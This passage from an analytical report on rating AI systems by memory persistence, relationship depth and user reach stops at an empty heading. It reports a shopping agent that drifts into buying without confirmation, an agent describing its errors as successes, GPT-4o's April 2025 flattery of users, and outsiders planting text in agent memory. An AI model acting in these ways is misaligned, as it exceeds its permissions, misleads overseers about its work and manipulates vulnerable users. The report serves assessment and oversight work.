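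One objection is that the neglect may be sensible. Much of what agents store is disposable, and many agents serve one trusted user, so elaborate permissions would be more trouble than they are worth. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state, but they argue for control where the state lasts and can affect something important. That limit is reasonable, and it means a rating should consider duration and control together, because duration affects how much can build up and control affects whether anyone can correct it.

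### How behaviour drifts while the model stays the same

A model's reply depends on its weights and on the text it receives. If part of that text comes from memory, and each conversation changes the memory, the same question can get a different answer in June than it did in January, even if the weights stay the same. This change can go wrong in four main ways.

The system may store an error and then build on it. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic, and saves this. From then on it suggests ordinary bakeries, and it may treat her clicks on them as further evidence that she eats gluten. (The mistake has a legal side too. EU law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correction, and California's privacy law treats some inferences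 about a person as personal information.)

Rewriting stored notes makes errors in them more likely. Many systems condense their notes at intervals, and each rewrite may drop or blur a detail. Suppose an AI companion rewrites its notes every night, with a 99% chance of preserving a given detail each time. The chance that the detail survives 365 nights is 0.99^365, or about 3%. Real losses are less regular, but a small loss per rewrite can become a large one over a year.

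Facts can also go out of date, as a correctly recorded address does when the user moves. If the system adds the new address beside the old one, a search may return either. Ding and colleagues cite Yadav (2026), who found that standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15% to 40% of the time when the underlying knowledge was changing. Correcting the fact may not be enough, because the system may have drawn conclusions from it. For example, an agent that learns of a new deadline may not reschedule the meetings it planned around the old one.

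Preferences can grow stronger through repetition. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent that she likes a quick checkout. The agent skips one confirmation, she doesn't object, and it stores this as a sign that she prefers fewer questions. After some months it buys things without asking. Nobody attacked the agent, and no single step looks alarming. Ding and colleagues describe work by Xu and colleagues (2026) on how routine use gradually weakens an agent's habit of asking for confirmation and widens the range of actions it takes. This overlaps with agentic escalation, since the agent does more on its own though its formal permissions haven't changed.

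Finally, if a system saves parts of the web pages, documents or messages it reads, an outsider can plant text in them, hoping the system will store it and later treat it as its own knowledge. The effect may appear weeks later, in a conversation where every message is harmless, so a filter that checks only the current message will miss it. In a shared store, other agents may copy the text before anyone finds it.

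### Experiments on accumulating memory

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experience into written lessons and keep revising them. One test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which require the solver to work out a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then worked through the same puzzles with the correct solutions supplied, revising its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one. The supplied solutions were the same in both cases, which suggests that the repeated revision caused the decline.

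A larger test covered 33 puzzles over ten runs. The model's average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles with memory, and 38.5% after ten. The comparison with no memory is slightly unfair because the set includes only puzzles the model can solve without memory, and none that memory might have made solvable. But this cannot explain the fall between the first and tenth passes, because the model used memory in both.

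Zhang and colleagues also let agents manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete it:

| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its result without memory, so its notes were still useful after they had deteriorated. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing at its best and finished ten points down.

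The tasks were puzzles and simulated activities such as online shopping, and the agents mostly stored lessons about how to do them. A companion mainly stores facts about a person. The experiments do not show whether such facts would survive rewriting better or worse than lessons. They might survive better because they are simpler, or worse because a detail such as a date is easy to lose.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to the companion's. Its benchmark simulates an agent's deployment over 50 to 200 sessions, in settings that include a personal assistant for diet, budget and schedule. A program plants facts in the conversations, changes some of them later and adds similar facts that are easy to confuse with the originals. At intervals the agent answers questions, and the program marks the answers against a fixed key. The researchers carried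 out over 400 runs with six models and ten memory systems.

Accuracy generally declined over time, though the speed and pattern varied between memory systems. Agents did especially badly on questions that required following a series of changes, such as how often a value had changed. This happened even when the full history was in the context window, so better storage alone would not have fixed it. An agent could also answer fluently after its memory had lost the relevant fact, so a user who judges the system by how confident it sounds would get no warning.

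Zhu and colleagues located failures by replacing parts of the memory system with ideal versions. If perfect retrieval from the agent's own notes fixes an answer, the notes contained the fact and the agent failed to find it. If the answer improves only when the agent also gets the original conversation, the notes had lost or distorted the fact. If the answer is still wrong, the agent is misusing information it has. The three problems need different repairs, although the user sees the same wrong answer each time.

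The benchmark measures whether agents recall and use facts, but not whether an assistant becomes more flattering or stops asking for confirmation, which may matter more for a companion or an office agent. Simulated histories may also differ from real ones. Ding and colleagues cite Milosevic (2026), who tracked a deployment over 15,000 messages and found that its memory grew steadily, while memory in synthetic tests stayed the same size.

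There is less evidence from systems in real use. Ding and colleagues describe a review by Wu (2026) of one always-on system over eight weeks. The review found failures in which the model described an error as a plausible success. Audits stopped known faults from recurring but could not predict new ones. A study of one system over two months cannot show how common such failures are, but it suggests that an operator should not rely on the agent's own account of whether its work succeeded.

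### Changes caused by a model update

Behaviour can also change because the developer replaces the model. A planned update does not count as behavioural drift, but the two can be hard to tell apart when they happen in the same month.

An operator with saved copies of the model and the memory can test whether a change in behavior comes from the memory or from a model update. The test is to ask the same questions with all four combinations of old or new model and old or new memory. If the change appears whenever the new memory is present, the memory caused it. If it appears whenever the new model is present, the update caused it. If it appears only when both are new, the two are interacting.

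An update can also damage the memory. Zhu and colleagues swapped the model partway through some runs and compared each with an identical run that kept the old one. When a new model took over maintaining written notes, it lost facts that the old model had preserved. Memory systems that store records and search them when needed were almost unaffected. Reinstalling the old model would not restore the lost facts, so the operator needs a copy of the memory from before the update.

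### When memory reduces error

A stateless system makes some mistakes because it retains nothing from earlier interactions. For example, a stateless assistant will recommend bread to an allergic user every time she doesn't mention her allergy. It also cannot learn from a failed attempt, and if it keeps no log, nobody can later reconstruct what information it had when it acted.

The experiments on faulty memory also contain evidence that memory helps. On AppWorld, a test built around simulated everyday apps, Zhang and colleagues found that the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory and 73% when given records of earlier attempts. The smaller GPT-5 Mini improved from 14% to 23%. In the puzzle experiments, agents that could choose what to do with their records mostly kept them in their original form, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense them each time.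 Much of the harm therefore seems to come from condensing the records, and a designer can avoid some of it by keeping the originals. However, those records keep growing, and a complete history of private conversations is an attractive target for attackers.

Memory can also be a safeguard. Ding and colleagues describe ProjectMem, which records a programming agent's history and warns the agent before it repeats a failed repair or edits a file that is known to break easily. They also describe CarMem, a memory for in-car assistants that stores preferences only in categories fixed in advance and removes duplicates and contradictions. A scale that counted only years of operation would put a long-running assistant of this kind in the top category, even though it might hold little more than a favourite radio station and a preferred temperature.

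### Rating the three systems

A three-level scale can take account of both duration and control:

- A system is rated 1 if nothing from one interaction affects the next.
- It is rated 2 if information carries over, but the operator limits what the system stores and for how long, and has shown that people can inspect, correct and delete it, including anything derived from it.
- It is rated 3 if information carries over without those limits, or if the operator has not shown that people can correct and delete it.

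The scale draws on CERT/CC for duration and on Ding and colleagues for control, but it has no official standing. Its top level ranges from a badly documented notebook to a store that hundreds of agents can alter. A fourth level could separate them, but it would create more borderline cases.

The loan model rates 1 because it retains nothing. The bank keeps records of its decisions, but the model doesn't use them. If the bank added "number of previous refusals" to the application file, its records would in effect become the model's memory, even though the model itself still stored nothing. One wrongful refusal would then make another more likely. Retraining the model on its own past decisions could also carry old errors forward, though that would be a planned update.

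The companion rates 3. It keeps months of conversation with each user, on any subject, and nothing suggests that users can see or correct what it has inferred about them. The rating could fall to 2 if the operator replaced this history with a short list of facts that the user approves, deleted each fact after 90 days unless the user renewed it, and tested that deleting a fact also removed everything derived from it. Some users would dislike this change, since they may value a companion less if it forgets conversations from months ago. The rating does not account for that loss or for any effect that being remembered has on users' feelings.

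The office agent also rates 3, mainly because of who can influence its memory and how it uses that memory. The agent reads messages from clients and suppliers, so people outside the firm can affect what it stores. To correct the false note about a client's new terms, the firm would have to find the note, any later notes that repeated it, and every message or record that relied on it. Deleting all notes after 30 days would not have helped, because the agent relied on this one within three days. Requiring an employee to confirm a client's agreement before the agent records it might have prevented the error, even if the agent kept the note for years.

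## Rating the relationship a system forms with its users

Tax software has high persistence and almost no relationship depth. It can hold ten years of a user's returns, including details of a divorce, an inheritance and the cost of a long illness. That is more than most of the user's friends know, but the user will readily switch to a cheaper product.

People can also grow attached to a program that remembers very little. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, matched keywords in what people typed and turned their statements into questions. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, recall that users became attached to it anyway. They also discuss LaMDA, a Google chatbot that could keep track of a topic within a session. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer trained in machine learning, announced after months of daily conversations that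 LaMDA was sentient. Rating either system's memory would not have predicted these reactions, so relationship depth needs its own rating.

### The four Relate tiers

Pasandi and Pasandi propose a scale called Relate, which has four tiers:

| Relate tier | Design features | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Tool use | Answers single, bounded requests | Calculator, search engine | Ordinary product safety and consumer protection |
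| 1: Instrumental relation | Learns the user's preferences and adapts to them | Recommendation algorithm, code assistant | Tell users that the system adapts, and let them control it |
| 2: Affective relation | Remembers the user, adjusts its emotional tone and smooths over misunderstandings in a way that seems attentive | LaMDA | Assess the emotional effects of the design and watch for dependence |
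| 3: Deep relational bond | Adds an explicit companion role, a consistent persona and features that encourage daily use | Replika, Character.AI | Prepare users for changes of personality, involve clinicians and protect vulnerable users |

Pasandi and Pasandi apply the scale to Replika, a companion app, as it worked before February 2023. Replika recalled earlier conversations, matched its tone to the user's mood and awarded points for frequent use. Users could name it, dress its avatar and choose a type of relationship with it, and about half chose a romantic one. Pasandi and Pasandi put it in Tier 3, as almost anyone would.

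The middle of the scale is harder to use. Persistent memory is a feature of Tier 2, but LaMDA is in that tier even though it remembers only within sessions, so the features work better as signs than as strict conditions. Pasandi and Pasandi concede that the boundary between Tiers 1 and 2 is blurry and that no validated questionnaire exists for assigning tiers. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a cheerful tutoring program that asks a pupil how her week went belongs in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

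The scale also has a different purpose from a risk rating. Pasandi and Pasandi ask whether people could owe moral consideration to an AI system when nobody can verify that it is conscious. At Tier 3 they recommend caution for the system's sake as well as the user's, because they think wrongly denying moral standing would be worse than wrongly granting it. A risk rating does not need that argument, but it can keep the list of design features and the principle that a company is responsible for the emotional effects of features it chose. Both apply whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

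The claim that harm gets worse with each tier needs more support than Pasandi and Pasandi give it. They assigned six known categories of harm from companion chatbots to tiers themselves, which explains their reasoning but does not test it. An event in February 2023 is better evidence that deep relationships carry their own risk. To comply with an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker removed romantic and sexual conversation from the app without warning. Users described grief and rejection. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School working paper which found that the share of posts about mental health on a Replika forum rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The starting level was very low, however, and people who are upset are more likely to post. Even a change meant to protect users, as this one was, can hurt those who have formed a bond with a chatbot.

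### How companion laws draw the line

Lawmakers have begun to define companion chatbots, and their definitions differ mainly in how much of a relationship they require. New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

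The scope of California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, depends more on what a system can do. It covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026. It adds Article 48, which protects users under 18 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition does not require a relationship between the system and its users.

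| Law | What brings a system under the law | Main exemptions | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Design that simulates a sustained relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Customer service, internal business use, and tools designed and marketed mainly for productivity, research or technical help | Probably outside in most cases |
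| California, SB 243 | Human-like responses and the capability to meet social needs | Customer service and other business uses, characters confined to a video game, simple voice assistants | Arguably inside, because capability is enough |
| New York, Article 48 | Generative AI that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses | Internal business use; customer service, productivity, research and technical tools that cannot discuss other subjects | Inside |

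New York narrowed its exemption for productivity tools within a year. Under Article 47, a company can rely on how it designed and marketed its product. Under Article 48, a research assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, a condition that general assistants don't meet because they can discuss almost anything. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out that the new definition can include tools that nobody designed or marketed as companions. AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot under the law. The Business Council of New York State, which lobbies for employers, had objected to the same wording in an earlier version of the bill, calling the definition far too broad in its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

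The two New York laws also impose different duties. An operator under Article 47 must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It must also remind users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

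Article 48 instead lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, flatter her, or bring up her emotions except in direct response to her prompt. It may not encourage her to keep their conversations secret or to isolate herself. It also may not use health or personal information that she gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A homework program could presumably use a record from an earlier session that a pupil struggles with fractions, but not one that her parents are divorcing.

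The law will also affect adults, because an operator must use a permitted method to check a user's age before offering the listed features. Until detailed rules are in force, the operator can rely on a user's own statement about age only if the user says she is a minor.

An assessor can use the twelve features as a checklist but not as a scale, because a single flattering reply to a minor could break the law, as could months of simulated romance. Several categories are also broad or undefined, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, who asks in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The same article reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.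 That approach depends more on the quality of each assessment than on a list.

### Attachment, reliance and harm

Whether these features hurt people is a separate question, and discussions of it often confuse attachment, reliance and harm. Attachment is a felt bond with the system, reliance is turning to it for comfort or help with one's emotions, and harm is a bad outcome that results from the relationship. A widower may be fond of a chatbot he never turns to when upset. A nurse may use one to calm down after every shift without feeling any affection for it. A teenager with no bond at all may be hurt by a cruel reply on the first day.

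Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for reliance and harm separately in real conversations. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes, for example, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. Annotators searched for both in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5% (12 conversations).

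The figure of 63.2% does not mean that most of these users relied on a chatbot too much, because the two most common behaviours are what a companion app is for. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion appeared in the most conversations (58 of the 72 with any behaviour on the list), and talking about one's private life occurred most often. More worrying signs were rare. Users suggested in five conversations that they had no need to talk to other people, and annotators found compulsive return to the chatbot only once. The marked messages were also concentrated, with 60.7% of them in just five conversations.

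The count of harms may include too much in some cases and too little in others. One of the 12 conversations was a short chat in which a user disliked a chatbot's humour and rejected its offer of friendship, which few people would call a serious harm. "Dependency" is on the list of harms and "emotional dependence" is on the list of behaviours, so the two lists overlap partly by definition. But the annotators could not count a lost friendship or a sleepless night unless the user mentioned it.

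The conversations also provide little evidence about long relationships. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, the median history covered less than three hours. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that the behaviours caused the harms. However, most conversations with signs of attachment or reliance contained no visible harm, which is a reason to rate attachment and harm separately.

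### A simulation and a trial

Long relationships are slow and expensive to study, so some researchers simulate them. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to simulate users aged 3 to 29 who talked with a companion every day for 30 days. They tested six models on 24 kinds of risk, with users at three levels of psychological vulnerability, for a total of 12,960 simulated days. Because no child took part, the scores, from 0 to 4, measure only how safely the models behaved towards simulated users and cannot show effects on anyone's development.

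Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the running average score is at least as high as the first day's score. By day 30, this share ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o.

Some models may have deteriorated, but these figures are weak evidence of it, because the measure would fall even if no model got worse. If a model's daily score simply varied around a steady average, about half of the trials would start above that average, and those trials would probably end the month below their first score. Across all six models, 47% of trials kept their first-day level, which is close to what chance alone might produce.

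The average scores are more useful because they do not depend on the first day. The two lowest of the 24 were both for simulated users aged 19 to 29, with 1.92 for encouraging their autonomy and 2.06 for helping them connect with other people. Shen and colleagues also found that problems with emotional dependence tended to show up early, so a test of a few days might catch many of them.

Randomised trials can give stronger evidence about cause. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. An assessor who assumed that personal conversations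 lead to dependence would have expected them to be more dependent.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Pasandi and Pasandi describe another randomised trial, a three-week study by Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in which the social effects of a companion chatbot depended partly on how human the user took it to be. Neither trial lasted long enough to show the effects of a year of daily conversation.

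### Evidence of benefit

Some users say a companion helped them a great deal. Maples and colleagues (2024), whose work Pasandi and Pasandi cite, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical populations but felt well supported by the chatbot, and 3%, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have recovered without it, but even a few prevented deaths would be a very large benefit.

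The possible harm is just as grave. Pasandi and Pasandi also describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, and the parties disclosed a settlement in January 2026. One case cannot establish how often such harm occurs or how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

The same relationship can both help and harm a user. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues talked to a chatbot about her family and said it had helped her through some of the hardest times in her life. The chatbot encouraged her to seek support from other people. When it suggested a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and that she was beginning to hate herself. The annotators recorded this as a negative emotion linked to the conversation, although the advice was sensible. A high rating for relationship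 depth should therefore mean that the relationship can have large effects on the user, whether good or bad.

### When users bond with a general assistant

A rating based on a system's intended purpose would miss many relationships. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on people who deliberately steer a general-purpose assistant into a relationship, and participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial also used a general assistant. A company could also easily manipulate the rating by describing its chatbot as a productivity tool without changing its affectionate manner.

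One reply is to rate how people actually use the system. The operator can survey its users, or ask some of them to donate conversations, and find out how many go to the system for comfort or describe it as a friend. It might also use software to detect signs of reliance. Nguyen and colleagues tried three open models on this task and found a satisfactory detector for 12 of the 14 behaviours they tested.

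Those detectors would be less reliable in practice than in the test, where one message in five showed the behaviour in question. One of the best detectors, for "emotional deference" (letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified), scored 0.931 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. In the full set of conversations, only 87 of 12,726 user messages showed this behaviour. If the detector's precision and recall were equal in the test, and it made errors at the same rate on the full set, it would correctly flag about 81 messages and wrongly flag about 220. (The real number of false alarms could be lower, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test.) Such a detector might help to estimate how common a behaviour is if someone checks a sample of its results, but it would be a poor basis for interrupting a particular user's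 conversation.

Monitoring users for signs of dependence also reduces their privacy, because the software has to read their most intimate messages. A company could use the results to keep lonely users online for longer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and giving users control over it. The operator needs only totals for a rating, so it has no reason to keep a dependence score for each person.

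Observed use also comes too late for the first rating of a new product. A companion app has no attached users on the day it is released, but the assessor can already examine its design and marketing, so these should set the first rating. Evidence of use can then raise the rating, but a lack of such evidence should not lower it while the design stays the same.

A system is harder to rate when only a small minority of users form a bond with it. If one user in a hundred treats an assistant as a partner, a low rating is accurate for most users but too low for the one who may need protection. A middle rating with a note about the minority seems the fairest compromise. The absolute number of these users belongs under population reach.

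### Rating the three systems

Three levels are enough for this dimension:

- A system is rated 1 if it handles impersonal tasks and there is no sign that users treat it as anything more.
- It is rated 2 if it is not a companion but has features that invite a bond, such as questions about the user's feelings, or if a minority of users regularly turn to it for comfort.
- It is rated 3 if its maker built or sells it for a continuing personal relationship, or if such relationships have become a common use.

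Level 1 combines Tiers 0 and 1 of Relate. Those tiers differ in whether the system learns a user's preferences, which the persistence rating already covers. Levels 2 and 3 roughly match Tiers 2 and 3, except that observed use can also place a system at either level.

The loan model is rated 1 because applicants never converse with it, and most will know of it only from a line in a letter from the bank. A refusal may make them angry, but that is an effect of the decision rather than of a relationship with the model.

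The companion rates 3 because its maker built it for continuing personal conversation. It would still rate 3 if every user were happy with it or if it were called a "wellness assistant". Erasing its memory every night would not lower the rating either, because people can form a bond with a system that remembers little. To lower the rating to 2, the maker would have to stop presenting it as a companion and remove features such as its persona, and the operator would then need evidence that users no longer treated it as a companion. Existing users might feel the change as a loss, as Replika's users did.

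The office agent rates 1 because its work is impersonal, even though it rates 3 for persistence. The rating would rise to 2 if some employees began writing to it regularly about their loneliness, or if the firm gave it a friendly persona and had it ask staff how they were coping. New York's exemptions for internal business use would probably still apply then, so the firm could not rely on the law to prompt a new rating.

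## Rating how many people a system reaches

If one user in a hundred treats an assistant as a partner, an assistant with 300 users has three such users and an assistant with 300 million has 3 million. The relationship rating reflects the share, and the population reach rating reflects the absolute number. The number matters because a harm that is rare per user still affects many people when there are enough users, and because a fault in a shared model can affect all its users in the same week.

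### A small share of a very large number

The best-known figures on rare harms come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied these shares by roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people a week in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

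At the same rate, about three people a week would show signs of suicidal planning on a service with 2,000 users, and an employee could follow up with each of them. No company has the staff to do that for 1.2 million people, so the only help most of them are offered is the model's reply.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms in order to catch most of the relevant conversations. As with the software for detecting reliance on companion chatbots, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the count of something rare. The three groups also overlap, so adding them up to get nearly 3 million would count some people more than once.

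The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Some people in any large population are suicidal, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who do not use a chatbot. The figures are useful for planning because they indicate how many people may bring a crisis to the system, but they do not show how many of those people got a bad reply. OpenAI tested replies on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its automated grading rated the new model 91% compliant with the desired behaviour. Multiplying the other 9% by 1.2 million would not give a valid estimate of bad replies, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

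### One fault, every user

Large numbers often make outcomes more predictable, because independent errors tend to average out. Suppose 1,000 human advisers have 1,000 clients each, and every adviser has a 1% chance of giving all their clients bad advice in a given month. The number of advisers who go wrong each month will average ten and usually fall between 4 and 16, so an average of 10,000 clients will get bad advice. If one model advises the same million people and has the same 1% chance of going wrong, the monthly average is still 10,000, but it comes from all million people getting bad advice in about one month out of 100 and none getting it in the other months.

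A record of several good years is therefore weak evidence that a shared model is safe. When the model has a bad month, the people seeking help may also overwhelm helplines and complaint offices that could cope with ten bad advisers.

ChatGPT had such a fault in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used to train the model. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable replies.

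OpenAI released the update because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery specifically. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably not have helped, since users who enjoy flattery will rate it highly however many take part.

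The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would have it later that day. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

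ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is an upper limit on how many weekly users encountered the fault, because some did not use ChatGPT in those five days or used a different model. Nobody has published a count of people harmed. Most users who encountered the fault probably got undeserved praise for a poem or a business plan. The danger was greatest for the small share of users who were delusional or in crisis, and the update reached them at the same time as everyone else.

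A shared model does have an advantage, because its operator can repair it for everyone at once. No authority could have corrected 1,000 flattering human advisers in a day. Improvements can reach users at the same scale. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The harm from a shared fault therefore depends largely on how soon someone notices it. The flattery was easy to notice, but a slight bias in advice about medicines might continue for months.

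### Published thresholds

Three European documents attach consequences to how many people a system or service reaches. The first is a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, prepared for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It became the basis for HUDERIA, the Council's method for assessing how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The other two are the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, and the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

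| Document | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA proposal of 2021 | People a system would affect, directly or indirectly, if it scaled up as well as possible | 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million | Adds 0.5 to 2 points to a risk score |
| Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | The provider must assess and reduce risks to society |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Registered business users in the EU, as one criterion among several | 10,000 | The law presumes a high impact on the EU market |

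Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, add scores for gravity, likelihood and number of people to get the risk score. Gravity and likelihood each score from 1 to 4. The number of people scores 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that. A total of up to 5 means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

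Suppose a system could do critical harm, which scores 3, but is unlikely to, which scores 1. If it affects 5,000 people, the total is 4.5 and the risk is low. If it affects 5 million, the total is 6 and the risk is moderate. Multiplying the number of people by a thousand adds 1.5 points, while making the harm one grade worse adds 1. Leslie and colleagues intend the number of people to be a "crucial but supplementary weight". They also recommend an oversight board that represents those affected if a system could affect over 100,000 people for ten years or longer and some harm to rights is at least possible.

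The scoring has some minor flaws. In one example, Leslie and colleagues rate a serious harm that is likely to affect up to 10,000 people as high risk, but their formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The top band for reach also starts at a million people, so a regional health app and ChatGPT could get the same reach score.

The Council of Europe has since dropped the bands. Its *HUDERIA Model* (2025) includes a question about how many people a system could affect, but gives examples instead of limits. These range from a small charity's chatbot, through a job agency's filter for 10,000 applicants a year and a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million people, to an identity platform for over 50 million. Separate questions cover geographical spread and how long the effects could last. Ministers approved the model in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*,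 but it has no legal force. The examples avoid the false precision of a cutoff at 10,000, though two assessors could easily disagree about where a system with 300,000 users belongs.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend only partly on reach. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A smaller model could fall below that threshold and still have 100 million users. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the numbers of business customers and end users. The number of business customers is a crude measure of how many people a model reaches, because one customer might be a small bakery and another a large bank.

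### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT has passed the Digital Services Act's threshold, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' mental well-being and elections. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this designation and that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU.

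The threshold did not work as an early warning. OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million monthly search users by October 2025, well over twice the threshold, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The designation came about ten months later, partly because the Commission had to decide whether a program that writes answers legally counts as a search engine.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the law should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue, however, that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They also note that search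 users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU. If Stan is right, the user count and the legal duties both leave out many of the conversations in which a user might form an attachment or take bad advice.

A user count can be disputed even when the law sets an exact threshold. The operator of the adult video site Stripchat reported about 31 million monthly users in the EU, after removing duplicate visitors and deducting another 49% for people who looked at one page and left. The Commission refused the deduction because it held that the visitor figures already excluded such people, and it counted about 62 million. The operator later revised its own figure to about 37 million. The EU's General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission has never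 set a counting method, and the court held that it did not have to. An organisation rating its own systems should therefore record its counting method alongside the number.

### Whom to count

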